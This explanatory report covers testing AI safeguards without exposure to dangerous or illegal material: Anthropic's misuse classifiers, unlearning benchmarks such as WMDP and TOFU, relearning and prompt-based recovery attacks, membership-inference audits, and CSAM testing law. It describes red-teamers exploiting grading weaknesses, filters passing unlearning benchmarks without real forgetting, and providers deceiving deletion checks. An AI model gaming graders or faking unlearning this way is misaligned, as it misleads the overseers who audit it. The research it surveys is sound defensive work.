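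Sharma and colleagues also used answers from a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, in testing. The model answered each of the ten test questions, and the team used its answers to generate the grading rubrics. Because the questions had to go to hundreds of red-teamers, the team chose ones that did not give away dangerous information, but the answer key was still hazardous. The answer key was also imperfect, because the most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and many high-scoring answers were probably less useful than an unrestricted model's.

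The training examples might not have to be accurate. A classifier mainly needs to recognise what a text is about, and instructions with the wrong quantities concern the same subject as correct ones. Examples with deliberate errors might therefore work nearly as well and do less harm if they leaked. But the process Sharma and colleagues recommend selects for dangerous material. They advise discarding refusals and irrelevant answers, and checking that generated attacks draw harmful answers from a helpful-only model.

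In the nuclear project, the most sensitive knowledge stayed with the NNSA, which already had it. This is better than copying it to Anthropic, but the list of indicators is still a small hazard because it shows what the experts consider worth watching for. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way. Every company that received the list would also have to protect it.

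Anthropic's safeguards plan lets some users access models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. Researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects may need this access, but the company then has to decide whom to exempt and keep other people from using the exempted accounts.

### Dependence on government experts

A company without access to the secrets needs someone with access to keep checking its filter. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told her that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

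Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency, but it would have nobody with the necessary clearance to update the indicators or check the labels on new prompts. The classifier would become less reliable as models and users' questions changed, and the company might not notice. The later work with intelligence agencies shows that the order did not end all classified testing, but those tests concerned hacking and would not replace the NNSA's knowledge of weapons.

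### A pause until the filters improve

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Separately, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

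Amodei's statement in that passage gives no detection rates and doesn't identify the subjects on which the classifiers fell short. It does show that a filter can become inadequate even if it catches the same share of attacks. If 5% get through, they can do more damage when the model behind the filter gives better answers. Anthropic could lower the threshold at which its classifiers block a conversation, but they could then refuse too many requests, as the prototype did with its 44% refusal rate.

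Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both improved detection, so there is room to improve the filters. A more capable helpful-only model could probably also write more realistic examples for training them. Anthropic would then have to guard a more capable model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

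## Testing whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but somebody then has to check that the unlearning worked. The obvious check is to ask the model about the forbidden subject, which requires a set of questions and their correct answers. Precise questions work better, because a model may answer vague ones badly whether or not it has forgotten anything. However, an outsider could also learn more from precise questions if they leaked.

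*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) divides the existing checks into two groups. Some compare the model's responses to questions based on the forget set with those of a model that never saw it. Others compare the two models' weights. Both need the forget set, either to write the questions or to know what to leave out when training the second model.

### Knowledge and records

People use unlearning for two purposes. A developer worried about weapons wants certain knowledge removed from a model, whatever documents it came from. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical record wants its influence on the model removed, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may entitle them to this.

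Success at removing dangerous knowledge does not imply success at removing the influence of particular training data, or the reverse. Removing every trace of one virology paper leaves the model with the same knowledge if other papers describe the same experiment. A model that has never seen a patient's record may still guess that somebody with type 1 diabetes takes insulin, so a correct guess doesn't mean that the deletion failed. A safety test therefore checks whether the knowledge is gone, while a privacy test checks whether the model behaves like one trained without the record. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examines whether benchmarks measure how well a concept has been removed or mainly how well training on particular data has been undone, and argues that a model's behaviour alone may not establish that unlearning succeeded.

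### Public questions and withheld ones

The forget corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used for their data filter comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a standard safety test of unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 cover biology, 2,225 cover computer security and 412 cover chemistry. They wanted any researcher to be able to run the test, but publishing questions about weapons could help attackers, so they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

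At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Experts also removed questions they considered sensitive, and two more reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team took legal advice on US export controls as well. In the process, it set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish.

The team's unlearning method, CUT, continues the model's training with two goals:

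*L* = *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards those of a prompt describing a novice in the subject, and away from those of a prompt describing an expert. The second keeps its activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. RMU, a related method that Shilov and colleagues compared with gradient routing, pushes the activations in a random direction instead. Both methods need hazardous text, so unlearning involves build-time exposure before anyone tests the result.

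The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after CUT. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biology | Computer security | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 → 29.3 | 42.9 → 24.9 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 → 30.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Li and colleagues then gave both models the 122 withheld questions. Each model was about as accurate on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This addresses the worry that unlearning might remove the safer knowledge tested by the proxy questions and leave the more dangerous knowledge intact. Unlearning apparently removed both kinds from these two models, at least as far as multiple-choice questions can detect.

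The comparison covers only one unlearning method and one subject. With 122 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the two sets. The withheld questions came from the same drafting process as the public ones, and the biology forget corpus consisted of papers the team had used to write questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence about hazards the team never considered. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison unless the team gives them the withheld questions.

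Low scores on both sets would not make a model safe to publish. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT doesn't prevent people who have the weights from teaching the model the material again. CUT also removed too much, causing large drops in scores on introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers access to the original model, but the developer would then have to keep and guard a model that still has the dangerous knowledge.

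With the proxy, people can run the public test without handling the most sensitive material. But the team still holds the 122 questions, and the best evidence that the proxy works depends on those questions.

### Invented authors

A test can avoid real hazards altogether by using invented facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The test has four steps:

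1. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers.
2. They choose a forget set of 2, 10 or 20 authors.
3. They apply an unlearning method to the model.
4. They compare the result with a model that learned only about the remaining authors.

The fourth step is possible because the invented facts are added in a short round of fine-tuning, so making a second model without some of them takes little compute. For real knowledge of virology, the equivalent would be training a new model from scratch on filtered data. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried made the model forget effectively. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) later reported a score of 0.99 out of 1 for closeness to the comparison model when the forget set covered two authors.

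TOFU avoids exposure to dangerous content by using harmless facts about invented authors. But forgetting these facts is probably easier than real unlearning. Everything the model knows about an invented author comes from 20 questions and answers, whereas its knowledge of virology comes from many documents and overlaps with ordinary medicine. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) preferred WMDP for their comparison because it doesn't require teaching the model the facts first. That teaching can damage the model's general abilities, which makes it harder to measure how much damage the unlearning itself does.

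### Remembering or relearning

Researchers have repeatedly found that supposedly forgotten knowledge comes back after a little further training or with a suitable prompt, and many have concluded that unlearning is shallow. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some of these tests cannot support that conclusion because they put information into the model. A model that then answers correctly may have learned the answer during the test, so its success doesn't show how much it knew beforehand.

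One experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known TOFU's invented authors. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. Since the model had no knowledge of these authors to recover, it must have learned patterns that run throughout TOFU. A model that had truly forgotten some authors could improve in the same way after training on the rest, and a tester might mistake this for recovered knowledge.

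Other tests leave the weights alone and put some extra text in front of each question, which a program has optimised to draw out forgotten answers. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information this text could hold in one published test, where it was 100 tokens long and each token came from a vocabulary of about 32,000:

Capacity of the added text = 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

Information in the answers = 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

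The second line counts the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions, roughly the score in that test. The added text was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain those answers. This is weak evidence that it contained them, because the program had worked with fewer than ten of the questions.

In a follow-up experiment on Llama 3.2, the team overtrained a copy of the model on the test questions. They used that copy and seven of the questions to optimise a piece of text, which they then added to the original model's prompt. The original model's accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that a prompt can bring in knowledge of the forget set. But the text may instead have helped the model use knowledge it already had, since this model had never undergone unlearning. A higher score after such a prompt therefore does not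 show whether the answers came from the prompt or the model.

Scores also depend on how the software gets the model's answer. It can pick the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, or have the model write an answer in its own words. In one test with added text, accuracy was 53.9% with the first method but only 26.3% with the second. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods and found that multiple-choice scores often made unlearning look more successful than it was. The scores also did not show how badly some methods had damaged the models' ability to write answers.

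Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and should reflect how people will use the model. They recommend that researchers state a limit on the information a test may add and report results for several answer formats. They also recommend checking whether a model can reproduce a passage from a prompt much shorter than the passage. If it can, the unlearning has failed, but if it can't, the model may still have the information in another form.

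A control model would make recovery tests easier to interpret. Researchers could give the same further training to a model that never had the knowledge, such as one trained on filtered data. If the training raised the unlearned model's score from 30% to 60% and the control's from 30% to 50%, the unlearned model could have learned about 20 of its 30 extra points from the training itself. The other 10 would suggest that some knowledge had survived.

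Some of the recovery is probably genuine. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much knowledge remained in the internal representations of unlearned models, and found that attacks succeeded more often on models that retained more. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that most methods mainly change the dominant components of those representations, which further training easily restores.

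The distinction between remembering and relearning may not matter much to a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If brief training on harmless text makes the model dangerous, publishing it is risky in either case. The distinction matters more to researchers choosing between unlearning methods, because a test that teaches the model the answers can make a good method look ineffective.

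### Benchmarks that a filter can pass

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tried three unlearning benchmarks without changing the models' weights. On TOFU, a program blocked answers when it found the name of an author in the forget set. It withheld 92% to 100% of the answers it was supposed to, depending on the size of the forget set, and left all the answers about other authors intact. This worked because nearly every question in TOFU names the author it concerns.

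Telling a small Llama 2 model to answer as if it had never heard of the Harry Potter books halved its score on a test of knowledge about them. The instruction also cut the model's score on an unrelated common-sense test from 58% to 19%, so it was a poor substitute for forgetting. Larger models followed the instruction better.

For WMDP, the team asked Llama 2 whether each question would be suitable for an ordinary college exam. If Llama 2 answered no, the software prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. This filter lowered the biology score from 63.7% to 47.5%, compared with 31.2% for RMU. The filter did better in chemistry, scoring 35.3% against RMU's 45.8%, but the comparison is unfair because RMU's makers had tried to remove only biology and computer security knowledge.

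Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through the company's own service and don't try to trick it. A filter may be enough under those conditions, but it offers no protection once the company publishes the weights. A benchmark that examines only outputs cannot tell a model that has forgotten from one with a filter around it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) makes a similar criticism of WMDP and other benchmarks. TOFU is a partial exception, because its statistical comparison with a model that never learned the facts would expose the filter, as Thaker and colleagues concede.

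### A definition for deleted records

For particular records, researchers can define successful unlearning exactly. Training involves chance, so a procedure can produce many different models from the same data. Let *U* be a model that learned from the records and then unlearned them, and *R* a model made without them. Unlearning meets the definition if, for every set *S* of possible models:

Pr(*U* is in *S*) ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr(*R* is in *S*) + *δ*

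The same must hold with *U* and *R* exchanged. The number *ε* limits how much more likely any outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and *δ* allows for a small exception. If both are zero, no test can distinguish the two procedures. If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.1, no outcome is more than 1.11 times as likely under one as under the other. If *ε* is 5, the ratio can reach 148.

Certified unlearning methods come with a proof that *ε* and *δ* stay within stated limits. Heuristic methods don't, so an auditor has to look for evidence in the models they produce.

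A common way to do this is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Suppose an auditor makes many unlearned models and many models that never saw the record. The guess is "it was there" for 60% of the unlearned models and 20% of the others. With *δ* at zero:

exp(*ε*) ≥ 0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3, so *ε* ≥ ln 3 ≈ 1.1

This would refute a claim that *ε* was at most 0.5. But with only 100 models of each kind, allowing for chance would lower the bound to about 0.5, which would not refute the claim. An auditor's bad guesses don't prove that the unlearning worked, because a better auditor might have guessed correctly.

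### Certified and heuristic methods compared

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used this approach on two small models, one that classifies images and one that predicts text from Shakespeare's plays. Each run of the audit works as follows:

1. The software randomly includes half of the candidate records in the training data and leaves out the rest.
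2. It trains a model and applies the unlearning method to the records it included.
3. The auditor, who has studied earlier practice runs, guesses which candidates the software included and may skip doubtful ones.
4. After repeated runs, a formula converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on *ε* with 95% confidence.

If unlearning were perfect, about half of the guesses would be correct. The table gives the bounds for four of the methods. For the image model, the records to forget were chosen at random.

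| Method | Does a proof apply? | Bound on *ε*, images | Bound on *ε*, Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 | Not tested |
| Further training on the retained data | No | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Training the model to do badly on the forget set | No | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | Only for simpler models | 142.5 | 4.18 |

A second certified method also had very small bounds, while the heuristic methods' bounds were often in the tens. The Hessian-based method had the highest bound. It has a proof, but the proof requires a mathematical condition called convexity, which the image model did not satisfy. An audit can therefore catch a provider that relies on a proof when its conditions are not met.

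The difference between certified and heuristic methods is less clear than it appears in the image results. One heuristic method left almost no detectable trace in the Shakespeare model, with a bound of 0.17. The large bounds also combine up to 3,000 guesses per run, so a slight advantage on each image can add up. A bound of 80 therefore does not mean that any single image is easy to identify.

For model clipping, the auditor guessed about six large batches of images instead of thousands of individual images. Even if it had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs, the team's formula would have given a bound of only about 3. The scores in the table are therefore not on a common scale, although a result near zero still means the auditor did little better than chance.

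The audit can also miss a lot. For model clipping, it found a bound of about zero even when the proven limit was 100,000, a limit far too weak to protect anybody. Either model clipping works much better than its proof guarantees, or the audit failed to detect what remained. In two simpler problems where the proven limit was 5, the audit's best bounds were 0.29 and 1.45.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, identify a further problem with membership inference. An auditor learns to distinguish training records from records the model never saw, but a record that the model has unlearned may resemble neither. They propose estimating a proportion *ρ* instead:

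Unlearned records ≈ (1 − *ρ*) × training records + *ρ* × unseen records

The formula compares the features that the model computes for each group, and a *ρ* close to 1 indicates successful forgetting. The audit doesn't require training many extra models. However, the formula treats the unlearned records as a mixture of the other two groups, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that they differ from both.

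### Evidence of deletion and the risk of leakage

Someone who asks a company to delete their data from a model may want evidence that the company complied. That evidence has to be a measurable change in how the model responds to the data. If outsiders can also measure the change, they can learn that the company once had the data and that somebody asked for its removal.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed a way around this. The company compares the probabilities that the original and unlearned models give to each token of an answer:

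*G* = average of [ln *p*(original) − ln *p*(unlearned)]

If the original model gives every token a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gives it 1%, the gap *G* is ln 50, or about 3.9. The unlearning is auditable if the gap is reliably larger for deleted data than for retained data. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven existing methods on TOFU, and none combined auditability, low leakage, good forgetting and good retention of other knowledge.

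The system has two stages. In the first, if the gap is too small to serve as evidence, the company trains the unlearned model further until the gap on the deleted data reaches about 6, which makes each token roughly 400 times less likely than in the original model. Used alone, this stage increases leakage. In the second stage, the original model drafts each reply to a user, and the software measures the gap for that draft. If the gap is too large, the software rejects the draft, blocks the words that carried its content and has the original model write another.

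The team measured leakage by how well an outsider could identify deleted data from the model's replies, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 0.5 (certainty). Across the methods, the outsider's score ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without the system and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it. On a benchmark of news articles, the system lowered the average score for retained knowledge from 0.57 to 0.38 because it also rejected many legitimate replies.

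This hides most of the evidence from outsiders while letting the company see it. But the company calculates the evidence itself, so the person who asked for deletion has to trust the company. The model that writes the replies also still contains that person's data, so the system is closer to a filter than to deletion. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights might use the widened gap to extract the data people had asked the company to delete. They therefore assume that the weights stay secret, and warn of severe privacy risks if a developer used the method on an open-weight model.

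### Proofs about the procedure

A company could instead show that it followed a procedure known to remove records. For example, it could divide the training data into separate parts, train a small model on each and combine their outputs. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the company removes it from its part and retrains only that small model. The combined system is then equivalent to one that never saw the record, so no auditor has to question it about the record's contents. However, the combined system may perform worse than a single model trained on all the data.

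The company still has to handle the record to remove it, and others need a way to verify that it followed the procedure. Xue and colleagues warn that providers may publish only favourable test results, and that a dishonest provider can deceive some existing checks while keeping the data. One solution is to have the data's owner run the check, so that nobody new sees the record. In a scheme called WaterDrum, owners put a hidden watermark in their text before anyone trains on it, and later use a secret key to look for traces of it in the model's output. If the traces vanish after unlearning, the deletion has probably worked. The scheme cannot help people whose unmarked data has already been used to train a model.

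Proofs and watermarks are much less useful for checking whether a model has forgotten dangerous knowledge, because both depend on identifying particular records in advance. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a weapon may not be able to list every document it learned from. Even a perfect proof that 100 papers no longer influence the model would not show what it had learned from other papers, so the developer would still need to test it with hazardous questions.

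## Testing for material that is illegal to hold or produce

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in most countries, so a researcher who collects examples for a test may be committing a crime. By contrast, researchers can usually write hazardous questions about virology legally. The law also restricts tests of image generators, which are models that turn a written description into a picture. The direct way to test whether one can produce CSAM is to ask for it, but intentionally generating such material is illegal in the United States, even for a test.

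The need for testing has grown quickly. Senator Cornyn, who has proposed a law on screening training data, cites nearly half a million reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of 2025, compared with fewer than 70,000 in all of 2024. The figures come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US hotline for such reports.

### Who may hold, train on or generate it

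Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most AI safety methods assume access to data and tests that the law forbids in this field. The team comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Their summary of who may do what mainly reflects US law:

| | Public | AI developers | Hotlines | Law enforcement |
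|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or view CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Hashes, short codes computed from files, let a company recognise known images without holding copies of them. In certain cases, developers may also be allowed to train a detector on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image) computed from child sexual abuse material (CSAM) found on their own platforms. To access the images directly, they need to partner with a hotline or the police.

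Only law enforcement is allowed to do everything in the table, but Kale and colleagues warn that it may lack the budget or technical skill to train detectors and test models. Hotlines hold the material but are not allowed to test whether a model can generate more of it. AI companies have engineers and computers but generally lack permission to hold the material or run such tests. No standard test set exists, and some developers report that they avoid this kind of testing entirely.

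Tests that use only lawful requests can still produce an illegal image. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Technology Coalition, an industry group, advises companies to set up a reporting procedure in advance, because they must report any illegal content to NCMEC or the relevant authority. Since 2024, US law has also required companies to preserve the material in such reports for a year. An image produced by accident is therefore seen by the staff who receive the report and stored by the company. The group has produced a standard report form for stating that an image came from a test, so that investigators don't look for a suspect or victim who may not exist.

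### Building a detector without seeing the examples

Thorn's engineers build detectors for material that they generally cannot store or review. David Rust-Smith, one of the engineers, said that when a model performs badly, they have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to look at the images (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). He said this limits how fast they can work and makes them rely heavily on good relationships with those partners.

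The arrangement resembles Anthropic's work with the US nuclear agency, except that Anthropic could write and read its own test prompts. An engineer who cannot see an image that a detector missed has to guess from someone else's description whether the cause was poor lighting, an unusual angle or a wrong label.

Hotlines can also give other institutions limited, secure access to CSAM for building detection technology. A body that already holds the images then controls the training, so nobody has to send out copies. The hotline still has to vet the visitors and check that the finished detector doesn't reveal the images it was trained on. Some safeguards for image generators need similar access. Kale and colleagues point out that methods for making a model resist harmful fine-tuning often require training it on the task the developer wants to block.

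Demand for detectors is likely to rise. In November 2026 the British regulator Ofcom finalised rules that will require large platforms to look for CSAM in publicly shared content, including previously unseen images. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Hashes of known images cannot identify new ones, so platforms will need classifiers, and somebody with legal access will have to supply or check the training examples.

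### A child wearing glasses

Researchers without such access can use a proxy, a harmless combination that a model might learn in the same way as the illegal one. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, used "child wearing glasses" to test a safeguard that child safety organisations recommend, which is to remove pictures of children from training data that includes adult sexual content. Removing CSAM alone isn't enough, because an image generator can combine things that it has only seen separately. The study had four steps:

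1. The team compared more than 20 automated methods of finding pictures of children. The best method found 94% of them.
2. They trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections of captioned pictures.
3. They asked each model for a child wearing glasses in a variety of ways.
4. Human raters judged whether the pictures showed one and how old the child looked.

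The team measured protection by the number of attempts a person would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, then:

Chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Suppose a filter cuts the chance that each attempt succeeds from 50% to 25%. The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success rises from five to 11, which would hardly discourage a determined person. A filter has to make success extremely rare before the number of attempts needed becomes a real obstacle.

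Creţu and colleagues found that models trained after most pictures of children had been filtered out could still produce a child wearing glasses with high probability within 12 attempts, only a few more than unfiltered models needed. The filter did make the children in the pictures look at least six years older. The researchers also found that people who can change a model's weights can undo the protection, even if the filter was perfect.

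Image generators often train on billions of pictures. If 50 million of them showed children, the best filter, which detected 94% of such images, would leave three million in the collection. The filter also impaired harmless uses, as the models had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to produce young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother".

Kale and colleagues tested another harmless pair of traits by training image generators on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, but none of blonde people wearing glasses. The models could still draw that combination, provided the training data contained enough pictures of each kind.

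### When a proxy result carries over

The finding that a filtered model can still draw children should carry over to the real case, because the filter removes the same pictures whatever the second concept is. The test may be a poorer guide to how easily the model combines the two concepts, because glasses are common in ordinary photographs and change only a small part of a picture. Sexual content may be rarer in a company's training data, especially if the company filters that too, so the model may learn to draw it less well.

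Some evidence suggests that a broad enough filter can work. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed all pictures of people from a model's training data and then could not get it to draw anyone. But few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people. The developers of another model removed pictures with a high score for sexual content from its training data, and other researchers later showed that it could still produce such pictures.

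A proxy is more informative when a safeguard fails than when it succeeds. If a filter cannot stop a model from combining children and glasses, a company has little reason to trust it to stop an illegal combination. Even if the filter had stopped the harmless combination, the model might still have been able to produce the illegal one, because it could have learned that one from different pictures or in a different way.

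The WMDP benchmark's developers could check their proxy against the 122 questions they had withheld, but Creţu and colleagues had no lawful way to do the same. An authorised body could make the comparison by testing a few models on both the harmless and the illegal combination and publishing only how closely the results agreed. If they agreed closely, other researchers could use the proxy with more confidence, at least for similar models and safeguards.

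Thorn uses a more cautious rule that requires no illegal testing. If a model can draw a child and can also draw a nude adult, Thorn treats it as capable of producing CSAM. This rule may wrongly flag a model that has learned both concepts but cannot combine them. It could also miss a model that can produce CSAM, since Mithani reports that removing one or both abilities might not fully prevent a model from doing so.

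The Technology Coalition accepts that legal limits reduce what a test can reveal, but argues that lawful tests still find weaknesses that are useful to know about. It also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report. A company that reports 500 harmful outputs from 1,000 attempts has a much higher failure rate than one that reports 500 from ten million, and a company that barely tests may report none.

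### British and American law

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law in England and Wales with US law. The team is from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The table gives their findings on CSAM, including images made by AI.

| Is it an offence to ... | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
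| create it? | Yes | Yes |
| possess it? | Yes | In part |
| distribute it? | Yes | Yes |
| make a tool designed to produce it? | Yes, under the 2026 Act | No |
| **Is there an exemption for testers?** | Created in law, not yet operational | No |

The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that purely synthetic child sexual abuse images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show a real, identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious value, so a tester cannot always tell from an image whether it is illegal. More recently, a US court upheld a constitutional right to possess obscene AI-generated images privately, but allowed the prosecution to continue on other charges, according to Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules that Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*. That right would be of little use to a company, because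 its testers would have to create the images and probably share them with colleagues. Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US ruling on such images would not hold in Britain.

Holding or supplying a model may also carry legal risk. Mai and colleagues discuss whether a court could treat a model's weights as data that can be converted into images, which might bring the model itself under existing laws on images. They consider this uncertain because weights don't correspond to particular pictures as a compressed file does. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, a team of German academics and a cybercrime prosecutor, warn in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to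 legal risk.

### Section 111

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses the testers' problem directly. Section 111 allows the government to create a defence for people it has authorised to test whether a technology can produce illegal sexual images, or whether somebody made or adapted it to do so. The system would work as follows:

1. A minister drafts regulations that set out the defence, and Parliament votes on them.
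2. The minister authorises particular testers, without a further vote in Parliament.
3. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation.
4. An authorised tester has a defence to the offences that the regulations cover, which can include making and possessing indecent images of children.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only empowers ministers to make the regulations. Mai and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the defence was not yet operational, so a tester could not rely on it.

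The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies could not find out when their safeguards failed because they were "legally blocked" from testing or faced significant legal risk if they tested. The Home Office left the details to regulations because technology changes quickly and the conditions are likely to be technical. To deal with authorised testers who seriously break the safety conditions, the Act allows the regulations to make a breach a criminal offence, punishable with a fine.

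The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, as possible testers. The power also covers extreme pornography and intimate images of adults made without their consent. Hanson, a government minister, wrote in a letter that an earlier version of the power covered only tests for CSAM, and that the wider version would also allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

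The Act separately makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a program designed to generate CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The official text marks this part as not yet in force. The offence has its own defence for people who can prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester relying on that defence might have to persuade a court after the test, whereas authorisation under section 111 would settle the test's legality beforehand. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* confirms that ministers could allow approved organisations to possess such programs to study what they can do.

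Section 111 mainly deals with exposure to illegal material during testing. Its definition covers testing whether a technology can create such material, which doesn't clearly include training a classifier to recognise it. The words "in connection with" testing might cover a classifier that grades the results of an authorised test, but a company building a detector for its platform would probably still need a partner with access to real examples.

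Authorisation also doesn't require anyone to run a test, so a company that doesn't want to know what its model can do could choose not to apply. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

### The case for an American safe harbour

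Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a US safe harbour law that would protect companies from prosecution when they test their models for CSAM in good faith. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders ignore such limits. Rust-Smith said Thorn would do more of this research itself if it were clearer which parts were legally risky.

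Pfefferkorn (2026) renewed the argument for legally protecting responsible testers in *There’s One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, after users had Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothing. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she wrote that current laws don't properly distinguish well-intentioned testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing. She later told PBS in *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that she wasn't sure the solution was as easy as the headline suggested.

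The Grok case only partly supports her argument. The company could have found much of the problem lawfully by testing the editing feature on photographs of consenting adults. A safe harbour would help a company find out whether safeguards that work for adults also work for children, but the lack of one does not explain or excuse a failure to run tests that are already legal.

Pfefferkorn cites computer security as a precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Before that, researchers who found a flaw had a reason to keep quiet about it. As Newser reports, she argues that this protection came only after major attacks by Russian hackers, and that Congress should not wait as long to protect people who test AI models. The department could issue a similar letter about testing for CSAM, but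 a later administration could withdraw it. Individual companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn thinks this would not work on a large scale.

The main fear is that offenders would pose as safety workers and use the safe harbour to generate CSAM. To address this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to people employed by or under contract to a particular company. This would exclude strangers who call themselves researchers, but an offender could still get a job at an AI company. It would also exclude independent researchers unless a company agreed to hire them, and companies may be reluctant to hire their critics. Britain's plan to approve testers individually could include outsiders such as charities, but it would create more work for the government.

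Another objection, which Pfefferkorn has heard in Congress, is that a safe harbour would help large technology companies when they ought to be punished. The industry does want one. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks states to protect good-faith research and red-teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct, and asks the federal government for clear protection for tests that involve images.

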